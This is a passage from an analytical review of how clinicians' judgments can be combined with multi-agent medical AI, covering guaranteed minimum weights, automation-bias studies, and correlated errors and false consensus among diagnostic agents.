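The calculations in the rest of this part of the argument are original and use invented numbers, so they illustrate how a minimum works but aren't evidence of how well it works. In the voting example, the clinician has an accuracy of 0.75, the imaging and laboratory agents 0.80 each, and the history agent 0.70. A minimum of 0.40 raises the clinician's share of the weight from 0.23 to 0.40, leaving the imaging and laboratory agents with 0.23 each and the history agent with 0.14.

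The minimum changes the outcome only when the clinician and the history agent oppose the other two agents. The clinician's side used to lose these cases by 0.41 to 0.59, and now wins them by 0.54 to 0.46. If the clinician is alone, the agents still win. If the imaging or laboratory agent agrees with the clinician, their side already won without the minimum. Any minimum between about 0.35 and 0.5 would have the same effect.

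Suppose the participants' errors are independent and the probability of a clot is 50% beforehand. Multiplying the individual odds of being right gives 4 × 4 = 16 for the imaging and laboratory agents, and 3 × 2.33 = 7 for the clinician and the history agent. The pair that the minimum overrules is therefore right 16 times out of 23, or about 70% of the time.

Such disagreements are uncommon, arising in about 7% of cases. The table shows the effect across all patients, under the same assumptions.

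| Rule | Correct diagnoses | Clinician right, group wrong | Clinician wrong, group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 75.0% | – | – |
| Accuracy weights | 88.0% | 3.0% | 16.0% |
| Minimum of 0.40 | 85.3% | 0.9% | 11.2% |
| Minimum above 0.5 | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |

The minimum weight of 0.40 lowers the group's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, but it prevents more than two thirds of the errors that the clinician would have avoided by working alone.

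A hospital might accept that trade for reasons that have little to do with patients. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, argue that institutions suffer most from errors that wouldn't have happened without the AI. If a clinician misses a cancer after following AI advice, reviewers may conclude that she would have found it alone, and a lawsuit may follow. Hardly anyone investigates when she finds a cancer thanks to the AI.

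In their illustrative example, a review uncovers 80% of the cancers missed because of the AI but only 1% of those found because of it. Using the AI raises the value of the medical outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40, on a scale the researchers made up. After they subtract the harm that blame does to the hospital, it is left with 0.15, less than it had without the AI.

A minimum weight would reduce the errors that attract this kind of blame. Patients may also be better off with the minimum if the hospital would otherwise abandon the AI, but they are worse off if it would otherwise have used accuracy weights.

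### When the clinician has already seen the advice

So far the clinician has voted without knowing what the agents think. If the clinician sees their estimates first, some of the guaranteed weight goes to the agents' opinion instead. Let x be the clinician's first estimate, y the agents' mean, w the clinician's formal weight and a the clinician's weight of advice. The clinician's revised estimate is (1 − a)x + ay, and the weighted average is

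w[(1 − a)x + ay] + (1 − w)y = w(1 − a)x + [1 − w(1 − a)]y

The effective weight of the clinician's own judgment is therefore w(1 − a). If a is 0.5, raising w from 0.25 to 0.50 raises the effective weight only from 0.125 to 0.25.

In the embolism example, x is 0.20 and y is 0.75, so the result is 0.75 − 0.55 × w(1 − a). It falls below the threshold of 0.5 only if the effective weight, w(1 − a), is above about 0.455. The table shows the results for a minimum weight of 0.50. The values of 0.31 and 0.44 are the averages from the trial by Bruun and colleagues.

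| Weight of advice (a) | Effective weight | Combined probability | Formal weight needed for "no embolism" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.455 |
| 0.31 | 0.345 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.64 | above 1, so not possible |

A guaranteed minimum weight works if the clinician ignores the agents' advice, but it stops working once the clinician's judgment moves more than about 9% of the way towards theirs.

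A minimum weight therefore does not directly address automation bias. It limits the agents' influence on the result through their own share, but not their influence through the clinician. The trials have to measure how far clinicians actually move towards wrong advice. A guaranteed weight might also change a, either because clinicians felt more responsible and checked more carefully, or because they assumed that the formula would correct their mistakes.

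Clinicians might also exaggerate their estimates. With a minimum weight of 0.40, an honest estimate of 0.20 leaves the combined probability at 0.53. If the clinician is convinced there is no clot and writes down 0.10 instead, the combined probability falls to 0.49 and the diagnosis changes. A clinician who knows the formula could do this regularly, which would make the recorded estimates much less useful for measuring the clinician's accuracy or weight of advice.

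### The cost in accuracy

The cost of a minimum depends on how large the clinician's errors are compared with the agents'. Here an error is the difference between an estimate and the probability that all the available evidence would justify. Let C be the variance of the clinician's errors and A the variance of the errors in the agents' combined estimate. Suppose the two sets of errors are independent and average zero. If the clinician's estimate has weight w, the average squared error of the result is

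w²C + (1 − w)²A

This is smallest when w equals

w* = A / (C + A)

Rearranging the first formula shows that any other weight adds

(w − w*)² × (C + A)

to the average squared error. That is the accuracy cost of a minimum, provided that the minimum is above w*. If it's below w*, it has no effect, because the clinician's record already justifies more.

Suppose C is 0.04 and A is 0.01, so the clinician's typical error is 0.20 and the agents' is 0.10. Then w* is 0.20.

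| Clinician's weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (agents alone) | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 0.0080 |
| 0.30 | 0.0085 |
| 0.40 | 0.0100 |
| 0.50 | 0.0125 |
| 1 (clinician alone) | 0.0400 |

Giving the clinician's estimate some weight helps, even though the clinician is much less accurate than the agents, because their errors partly cancel. A modest minimum weight also sacrifices little accuracy. At a minimum of 0.40, however, the benefit is gone, and any higher minimum is worse than using the agents alone. In general, the benefit disappears when the minimum reaches twice w*.

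Lehner and Yeo claim in an appendix that any weighted average of two independent judgments is more accurate on average than either judgment alone. The table contradicts this, because an equal average has a larger error than the agents do.

The harm from a guaranteed minimum also grows as the agents improve. If better models reduced A from 0.01 to 0.0025, w* would fall to about 0.06, and any minimum above 0.12 would be worse than using the agents alone. A minimum that is sensible for a hospital this year might be harmful after one or two model updates.

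This example favors the clinician by assuming that their errors are independent of the agents' errors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when everyone reads the same scan, w* falls to zero, and any guaranteed minimum weight above zero would make the result less accurate.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a more general model. A person who combines information perfectly always adds something to the AI, because they can pick out the part of their evidence that the AI lacks. But a person who treats overlapping evidence as separate does worse than a sufficiently capable AI alone. If the overlap is severe, this happens as soon as the AI becomes more capable than the person. A fixed minimum weight doesn't separate the clinician's new evidence from what the agents already have. If the clinician knows that another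 hospital treated the same symptoms as heart failure, giving the agents that fact may be more useful than giving the clinician's whole opinion more weight.

A numerical example illustrates the insurance argument. Suppose each of the three agents has an error variance of 0.03. If their errors are independent, their average has a variance of 0.01, and a minimum of 0.40 adds 0.0020 to the squared error compared with the best weight of 0.20. If the agents all make the same errors, their average has a variance of 0.03, and the best weight for the clinician is 0.43. A hospital that wrongly assumed independence and used 0.20 would have a squared error of 0.0208, which a minimum of 0.40 would reduce to 0.0172.

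The minimum improves the result by 0.0036 if the agents share all their errors and worsens it by 0.0020 in the other situation, so it's worth having if the chance that they share all their errors is above about 36%. The chance could be that high for agents that run on one model. But a hospital can also test how often its agents fail together and adjust the weights, so the minimum is mainly useful as protection against failures that nobody has measured yet.

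Deference affects both how much accuracy a guaranteed minimum loses and how much protection it gives. If the clinician moves halfway towards the agents, a minimum of 0.40 produces an effective weight of 0.20, which is the best weight in the first example. The minimum then loses no accuracy, but it also gives little protection. This suggests a more modest reason to raise the clinician's formal weight, which is to avoid counting the agents' opinion twice. If w* is 0.20 and clinicians usually move halfway, a formal weight of 0.20 gives their own judgment an effective weight of only 0.10, and a formal weight of 0.40 corrects this.

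### Other ways to set the minimum

Instead of fixing the clinician's share, a hospital could guarantee that the clinician never counts for less than the most accurate agent. In the voting example, this would raise the clinician's share only from 0.23 to 0.28, and no diagnosis would change. The advantage is that the clinician's vote would keep pace with the agents as they improved, but adding more agents would still dilute it.

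A temporary minimum would apply only until the clinician had a long enough record, perhaps 200 cases with known outcomes. After that, accuracy would determine the clinician's weight. This would keep bad luck in a short record from reducing the weight too far, so it would suit people who accept accuracy weights in principle but don't trust the early measurements. It would not satisfy people who think clinicians should keep a share because they are responsible for the diagnosis.

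The minimum could also apply only to an independent first judgment, so that a is 0 and the clinician's formal and effective weights are the same. This version would do the most to preserve the clinician's own opinion, but also any mistakes in it. Suppose the minimum is 0.60 and the imaging agent then finds a clot that the clinician overlooked and raises its estimate to 0.99. With the clinician's first estimate fixed at 0.20, the combined probability would be about 0.45, and the hospital wouldn't treat the clot.

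## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Giving clinicians a guaranteed weight or the final decision does little good if they adopt the agents' mistakes. In experiments, the reported rate of adopting wrong AI advice ranges from a few percent of judgments to most of them. Much of this variation comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Nearly all the experiments tested a single AI adviser.

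### Measuring deference

Suppose a clinician sees 100 patients who may have an embolism, and an AI adviser is wrong about 20 of them. Before seeing the AI's advice, the clinician diagnoses 15 of those 20 correctly. After seeing it, the clinician abandons the right diagnosis for six patients and keeps it for nine. The clinician had already misdiagnosed the other five, and the AI's advice matches those diagnoses. Suppose also that with correct advice, the clinician would have diagnosed 19 of the 20 correctly.

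| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Switches from right to wrong, among all patients | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Switches from right to wrong, where the clinician was right and the AI wrong | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Accuracy on the 20 patients, with no advice and with wrong advice | 75% and 45% |
| Accuracy on the 20 patients, with correct advice and with wrong advice | 95% and 45% |

All four rows describe the same clinician, so a researcher could truthfully report either a problem affecting 6% of cases or a drop of 50 percentage points.

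Counting switches comes closest to the definition of automation bias, because it identifies cases where a clinician had the right answer and gave it up. The resulting rate depends heavily on the denominator, though. If the AI is rarely wrong, switches will be a small share of all cases even when clinicians follow nearly every error. People also change their minds without advice, particularly if weeks pass between the two judgments, so the AI's advice doesn't cause every switch. The method also requires clinicians to record a first judgment, which may make them more attached to it. If so, the study would understate deference in hospitals where clinicians don't record one.

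In a seeded-error experiment, researchers insert wrong advice and measure accuracy. Participants don't have to record a first judgment, so the procedure can be closer to ordinary use. In the example, wrong advice lowers accuracy by 30 points compared with no advice, which is the harm it does. The gap between wrong and correct advice is 50 points because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. Neither comparison shows how often clinicians make errors in practice, since the researchers decide how many errors to insert and how plausible to make them.

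The weight of advice detects movement that doesn't change the diagnosis, but it can take awkward values. Suppose the embolism clinician distrusts the agents so much that, after seeing their mean of 0.75, they lower their own estimate from 0.20 to 0.10. The weight of advice is then −0.18. Researchers often replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, which can hide part of the effect, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They also describe an alternative that always lies between 0 and 1:

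r = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Both measures equal 0.5 for a clinician who moves halfway towards the advice. However, r is 0.13 for the clinician who moved away from it, so resistance shows up in r as a small amount of reliance.

Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average. General practitioners who used an AI to estimate the risk of cancer moved about 54% of the way. But an average of 50% could mean that every clinician moved halfway, or that half ignored the advice and half adopted it completely. In the embolism case, if every clinician moved halfway, they would all end at 0.475 and withhold treatment. If half adopted the advice completely, that half would treat the patient.

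### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The best-known figures come from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

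Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience helped noticeably only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the images incorrectly. A department that checked its doctors only on cases the AI got right could easily miss this difference.

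The table compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how much worse the radiologists did than they would have done alone. BI-RADS has several categories, so an incorrect rating isn't necessarily the one the AI suggested. Sánchez also points out that the AI's error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems hospitals use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong AI advice can mislead even experts, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in hospitals.

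Omission errors have received less attention. In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This suggests that the AI's failure to mark these cancers led readers to miss nearly half of those they would otherwise have found. The researchers included an unusually large number of AI errors, so the result may not apply to routine screening.

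### A randomized trial with ChatGPT

In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors with AI training would still follow wrong advice from a language model. The trial ran from June 20 to August 15, 2025. Its participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to look at recommendations from GPT-4o.

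Twenty-two physicians received GPT-4o's recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Three physicians then scored each answer without knowing which group it came from, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint of a trial later published in *NEJM AI*, reports that physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%. The physician's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

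Reports of the trial usually give the gap in scores as 14 points, but the raw gap between 84.9% and 73.3% is 11.6 points. The 14.0 is an adjusted difference (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) from a statistical model that allows for other differences between the groups. An adjusted gap can be larger than the raw one if, for instance, the physicians who received the errors would otherwise have been expected to do slightly better. The Italian news agency LaPresse mixed up the two figures when it described the fall from 84.9% to 73.3% as a drop of 14 points.

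Either figure probably understates the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the recommendations in the error group were sound. If the averages cover all six cases and the error group did as well as the other group on the three unaltered ones, it averaged about 62% on the cases with errors, 23 points below the other group. Many physicians in the error group also never saw an error, since only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

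As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that training didn't prevent the problem, but not whether it reduced it. The trial also had no group without AI advice. If these physicians would have scored 73% on their own, the wrong recommendations did no harm on balance and the whole difference is the benefit of good advice, whereas if they would have scored 85%, the whole difference is harm. Their unaided score may well lie in between, but the trial didn't measure it.

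### Whether experience protects clinicians

Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda, two researchers who wrote to *NEJM AI* about this trial, say that physicians with more than ten years of experience were more vulnerable to wrong AI advice than younger colleagues. LaPresse quotes them as saying that clinical experience does not protect physicians from the temptation to trust AI blindly.

A sample of 44 physicians is too small to support that conclusion. Only 22 of them received wrong recommendations. Even if exactly half of those 22 had more than ten years of experience, each group would have only 11 people, and a few unusual scores could reverse the result. The preprint's abstract doesn't mention an effect of experience.

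Most other evidence points the other way. Dratsch and colleagues found the smallest drop among very experienced radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used a ratio that is above 1 when the AI tends to mislead clinicians. The ratio fell steadily from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of experience.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports an experiment with radiology residents that used case materials from ChatGPT-4 Turbo. The residents chose the right management in 126 of 150 assessments (84.0%) when the AI risk estimate was correct and in 101 of 150 (67.3%) when it was wrong. Accuracy fell sharply among early-stage residents but stayed about the same among advanced residents.

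These results could be compatible with the letter's claim if skill at the particular task, rather than years in the profession, protects people from following wrong advice. A radiologist who has read thousands of mammograms can check a suggested category against the image, but a physician with 15 years in one specialty may be less able to check advice on six cases from across medicine. The ChatGPT trial is too small to test this explanation, so there is no good reason yet to think that seniority makes doctors more vulnerable.

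### Wrong advice from a machine or from anyone

Responding to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that any inaccurate information would have a similar effect. The physicians might have done just as badly if a colleague had confidently suggested the wrong disease, in which case blaming automation bias would be misleading.

The trial can't answer this, because nobody received the same errors from another source. A better design would give physicians the same cases under at least three conditions:

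- no advice
- wrong advice that they believe comes from an AI
- the same wrong advice, word for word, that they believe comes from a colleague

If the scores were 80%, 65% and 65%, wrong advice would have lowered the score by 15 points whatever its source, and Zwaan and her co-authors would be right. If physicians who thought the advice came from a colleague scored 75% instead, 10 of the 15 points would depend on believing it came from an AI.

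In one experiment, researchers attributed the same incorrect advice to either an AI system or a human expert, and physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases, according to Sánchez. In a trial by Bruun and colleagues, professionals changed their judgments more in response to an algorithm's advice than to the same advice from a supposed colleague. The trial measured the size of those changes rather than errors. Attributing advice to an AI may therefore increase how much people change their judgments without making much difference to how often they end up wrong, but two experiments on different tasks can't establish this.

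Keeping the wording identical also leaves out differences in writing style, which may matter. A language model can produce a fluent, well-organized argument for a wrong diagnosis in seconds, while a busy colleague would probably write one line. A fourth condition, with the wrong diagnosis in a colleague's own words, would show whether the style of the advice affects how often clinicians follow it.

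If doctors trust advice too much in general, warning them about machines misses most of the problem, and hospitals need to have them check the evidence whoever gives the opinion. But the patient is harmed whether doctors trust all advice too much or only advice from machines. The comparison with no advice matters more for deciding how much weight a clinician should have, because it shows how much clinicians still use their own judgment when they receive advice.

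### Errors that clinicians would have made anyway

Doctors and AI systems often make the same mistake independently, especially on hard cases. A study that only counts how often doctors agree with wrong advice will therefore overstate how often they defer to it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) addressed this by running the AI in every consultation but hiding its suggestions in some.

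Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A commercial AI assistant that ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini listened to the conversations. In the consultations where its display was on, it showed a changing list of possible diagnoses, with short reasons and suggested questions. The researchers then checked whether the physician's first diagnosis matched one of the assistant's main suggestions in the consultations where those suggestions were wrong.

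When the physicians could see the wrong suggestions, their diagnoses matched them in 55.8% of consultations, after statistical adjustment. When the suggestions were hidden, the diagnoses still matched in 38.8%, so about two thirds of the apparent deference would have occurred without any advice. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.09), and the confidence interval runs from a slight decrease in the odds of matching to a fivefold increase. The researchers list the company that makes the assistant among their affiliations. They also chose difficult cases, on which both physicians and AI would be expected to make more mistakes.

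The 17 points are the better estimate of automation bias, but the full 55.8% would be the relevant figure for HetMedAgent's adjustable threshold, because the threshold rises even when the clinician has made the same mistake independently.

A study can also overstate how often physicians defer to AI if it counts a failure to improve as deference. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to diagnose five patients each, before and after seeing ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 and then its reasoning. When the model had missed the correct disease, the physicians' performance often failed to improve or declined. The study put "unchanged" and "declined" in one category, so a physician who rejected all ten wrong suggestions and kept a correct diagnosis would be grouped with those who got worse.

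### Pathologists under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues measured both switches and the influence of advice in one experiment. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 small tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's prediction on the screen. In each session, the experts judged half the images under time pressure.

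The experts replaced an accurate first estimate with an inaccurate one after wrong AI advice about 7% of the time, similar to the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies in other medical fields. If the 7% is a share of all 560 pairs of estimates, it amounts to about 39 cases. A rate calculated this way depends on how often the AI was wrong, so it can be low even if experts often follow wrong advice. For example, if there were only 100 cases in which the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong, the experts would have followed the wrong advice in 39% of them.

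The 7% may include some ordinary inconsistency. The two-week gap kept the experts from simply remembering their first answers, but estimating the percentage of tumor cells by eye is imprecise, and the same person could give a different figure on another day. A second unaided session would have shown how many accurate estimates become inaccurate without an AI.

In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's prediction had almost as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, which is equivalent to a weight of advice a little under 0.5. The results on influence don't depend on a cut-off between right and wrong.

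Under time pressure, the experts didn't switch from a right answer to a wrong one more often, but when they did, their final estimates were further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI when they had less time. This supports one argument for escalation, that it gives doctors more time for difficult cases.

Experts with more professional experience, and those who were more confident when working alone, relied less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. A system that gave clinicians extra weight for sounding sure after seeing the agents' advice could therefore end up giving that weight to the agents. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, but their confidence did not vary with the AI's accuracy.

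### Trust in an agent that shows its work

An AI agent can search guidelines, use a clinical calculator or enlarge part of an image, and show each step to the doctor. Seeing these steps might help doctors recognize the agent's errors, or it might make the errors more convincing. Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*.

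Three physicians ranked answers to 315 cases that included medical images. The answers came from OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and GPT-4o, all queried in June 2025. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each answer was correct. o3 with tools was right only 34.9% of the time, so the physicians had many errors to catch.

The physicians gave first place to 49 of the wrong answers from the version with tools (23.9%) and 67 of those from the version without (27.4%). Yan and colleagues call these cases over-reliance. Only five of the correct answers from the version with tools (4.6%) missed first place, compared with 37 of those from the version without (52.9%).

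However, the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case, even if all three were wrong. Ranking at random would put a third of the wrong answers first, so 23.9% shows some ability to recognize errors. The physicians might not have acted on the wrong answers they ranked first. They also sometimes had to reject a correct answer, because when two models were right, only one could be ranked first.

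The study is therefore weak evidence about how often doctors follow wrong advice, and the doctors never recorded their own diagnoses for comparison. They judged the reasoning of the version with tools trustworthy in 265 of the 315 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. Yet the share of its wrong answers ranked first was only 3.5 percentage points lower than for the version without tools, a difference that chance could easily produce with about 200 wrong answers from each. Yan and colleagues report a statistically significant improvement on a measure that combines over-reliance with the rejection of correct answers, but most of that improvement comes from fewer rejections of correct answers. This hints that showing the agent's reasoning made doctors more willing to accept correct answers but did not make wrong ones much easier to spot.

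### Copying in a working clinic

All of these studies used test cases. Doctors responsible for real patients might be more careful. The largest trial in a clinic, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that doctors copied the AI.

The trial involved 111 specialists and 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use a chatbot called PreA on their own, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. PreA, which ran on a model the researchers call GPT-4.0 mini, asked patients about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report.

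Tao and colleagues tested whether clinicians had copied from PreA, which should have made their notes about its patients differ from their other notes. A classification program did little better than chance at telling the two sets apart, with an F1 score of 0.57 (P = 0.81). Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also found no significant differences. The researchers consider this compelling evidence against direct copying.

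This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but much weaker evidence about how often specialists follow wrong advice. Suppose PreA's diagnosis was wrong for 10% of the 691 patients who used it alone, and specialists followed a third of those errors. That would affect 23 notes, or about 3%, and a program that looks for general differences between hundreds of notes could easily miss them. The same specialists saw patients from all three groups. If PreA gradually changed how they practiced, their notes on other patients would have changed too, and the difference between the groups would have disappeared.

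The researchers also compared 576 of PreA's reports with the specialists' notes. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases and disagreed in fewer than 6%. In the rest, the specialist hadn't recorded a diagnosis. When the specialist had recorded one, it matched PreA's more than 90% of the time. This could mean that PreA was accurate and the specialists judged independently, or that the specialists deferred to PreA. To find out which, the researchers could have had every patient use PreA and then hidden some of the reports from the specialists, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their assistant's suggestions.

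The PreA trial should still somewhat lower estimates of how often clinicians follow wrong AI advice. In the mammography experiment, wrong advice changed most of the less experienced readers' ratings. If specialists had deferred to PreA that much on everything it wrote, including its phrasing and choice of tests, their notes would probably have shown some trace of it.

### Several agents at once

None of these experiments measured what clinicians do when several specialist agents agree on a wrong diagnosis, or when the agents disagree. The assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested has one agent that consults clinical guidelines and another that proposes diagnoses, but physicians saw a single combined display. Yan and colleagues studied one agent, a single model with several tools. Participants in the MDT-Room study saw specialist agents argue, but the study didn't report the participants'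 accuracy.

Results from a single adviser don't directly extend to a group, because the effect depends on how clinicians interpret agreement. The pathologists gave one AI almost as much influence as themselves. Suppose the embolism clinician gave each of the three agents the same influence as their own first estimate. The clinician's weight of advice would be 0.75, and the estimate would rise from 0.20 to about 0.61, so the patient would receive treatment for a clot. If the clinician treated the agents as one adviser after realizing they ran on the same model, the estimate would rise only to 0.475, and the diagnosis would not change.

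Disagreement among the agents might have the opposite effect. If two agents report a clot and the third reports heart failure, the clinician has a reason to look at the evidence again and a competing argument to consider. But the clinician might also side with the majority, or reject the advice of all three, including any that is correct.

An experiment could test this fairly easily. Clinicians would record a first diagnosis and then see the same wrong suggestion from one agent, from three agents that agree, or from two agents while a third disagrees. The researchers would tell only some of the clinicians that the agents share a model. Another group would receive no advice, so that the researchers could subtract the mistakes clinicians make on their own.

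## What the clinician's judgment adds to the agents'

Even if a hospital's clinicians never gave up a correct diagnosis because of an agent, the hospital would still have to decide whether their opinions were worth including. That depends on how accurate the clinicians are and whether their mistakes differ from the agents'. A clinician who misses the same blood clots as the agents can't help catch them, however accurate the clinician is otherwise.

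### Correlated errors

The correlation between two participants' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If k agents are equally accurate and each pair has a correlation of r, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging this many independent agents:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each agent's errors have a variance of V, the average of k independent agents has a variance of V / k, and a correlation of r between their errors multiplies that by 1 + (k − 1)r. Three agents with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4, independent agents.

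| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The effective number can never exceed 1 / r, so at a correlation of 0.6 even a hundred agents count as fewer than two independent ones. Adding a mediocre clinician whose errors are independent of the agents' can therefore help more than adding several more agents. If the clinician's typical error is twice as large as one agent's, its variance is four times as large, and the clinician adds 0.25 to the effective number. Three agents and this clinician, combined with the best weights, count as 1.61 independent agents, compared with 1.56 for ten agents without the clinician.

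The same arithmetic can count against the clinician. Take the earlier example in which the clinician's typical error is 0.20 and the typical error of the agents' combined estimate is 0.10. With C and A as the two variances, and K as r × 0.20 × 0.10, the best weight for the clinician is

w* = (A − K) / (A + C − 2K)

| Correlation between clinician and agents | Best weight for the clinician | Average squared error |
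|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0080 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0094 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0100 |

At 0.5, the clinician's error is equivalent to the agents' error plus unrelated noise. The clinician's estimate is in effect a less accurate copy of the agents' estimate, so the best policy is to use the agents' estimate alone.

The clinician's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals the agents' typical error divided by the clinician's. If a model update halved the agents' error to 0.05, a correlation of 0.25 would reduce the weight to zero. Clinicians who want to keep contributing as the agents improve therefore need evidence that the agents don't have. Becoming slightly more accurate at reading the same scan may not help much.

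### How agents reach a false consensus

Using the formula requires knowing r. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* gives reasons to expect a high r, though it doesn't estimate it. The researchers examined six multi-agent systems, including MedAgents, ColaCare and HealthcareAgent, on three sets of written medical questions and three sets of questions about images. They collected 3,600 records of the agents' discussions, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for text and Gemini 3 Flash for images. They drew up a list of ten types of failure from 720 of these records. Two clinical experts checked 360 other records and found no further types.

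An AI auditor then observed the systems in 14,400 cases, with four choices of language model for each kind of question, and recorded every failure without intervening.

| Failure | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Stating facts or image findings that the case doesn't support | 16.6% |
| Not using the image or other input the question depends on | 4.6% |
| Choosing specialists who don't fit the question | 22.7% |
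| Answering without specialist knowledge | 42.7% |
| Repeating first opinions instead of rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
| Leaving conflicts between agents unresolved | 9.3% |
| Accepting a claim because of the agent's role | 28.8% |
| Dropping a correct minority opinion | 5.1% |
| Overlooking contradictions in the reasons for an answer | 5.5% |
| Reversing an answer between rounds | 18.5% |

The figure for choosing specialists covers only systems that select specialists for each case, and the figure for reversals covers only cases with answers from more than one round.

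These rates are probably somewhat too high. Panels of three medical experts checked 400 of the auditor's decisions, 200 of which reported a failure, and rejected 48 of those reports. The auditor rarely missed a failure that the experts saw.

Repeating an opinion is also reasonable if the opinion is right, but it does harm when an early mistake goes unexamined and every later agent builds on it. In one case, an agent chose the correct answer about a pathology image but mistook a specimen label for a surgical clamp. The other agents accepted this and discussed a surgical scene that wasn't there. The group then agreed unanimously on a wrong answer, which counts as perfect convergence by the entropy measure that Kim and colleagues used for MDAgents.

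In another case, three specialist agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging cancer from the lymph nodes. The agent that summarized their views attributed the differences to terminology. A clinician told only that the three agents agreed would probably have given their answer more weight than it deserved.

In the first round, 35.3% of attempts to combine opinions involved accepting a claim because of the agent's role, and this rose to 68.8% in the third. The rate of dropping a correct minority opinion rose from under 4% in the first round to more than 17% in later ones. Part of the rise may be because later rounds have harder cases, since the agents presumably settle easier ones quickly.

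The test questions were much simpler than real consultations, and no clinician took part. But the failures suggest that a clinician could contribute by examining the specimen directly. Someone holding it would immediately recognize the label as a label, which would not be clear from the agents' final summary.

### Specialists created by instruction

If a "radiologist" agent and a "surgeon" agent had different knowledge, their errors would overlap less. But in most systems, they differ only by a line in their instructions. The audit found that HealthcareAgent's specialists failed to use specialist knowledge in 91.4% of cases. In one example, an internal medicine agent described a specimen as "reddish" and "moist" but didn't look for signs of bleeding. MedAgents recruited a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon to assess a slide of cervical tissue, but no pathologist.

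*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of system on 300 solved cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each of eight pipelines, a single language model played every specialist. The specialists wrote separate opinions, then reviewed and revised them as a "consilium" to produce one report. The researchers used physicians' ratings of the output for 110 cases to calibrate an AI judge, which then scored 3,040 final reports on the other 190 cases.

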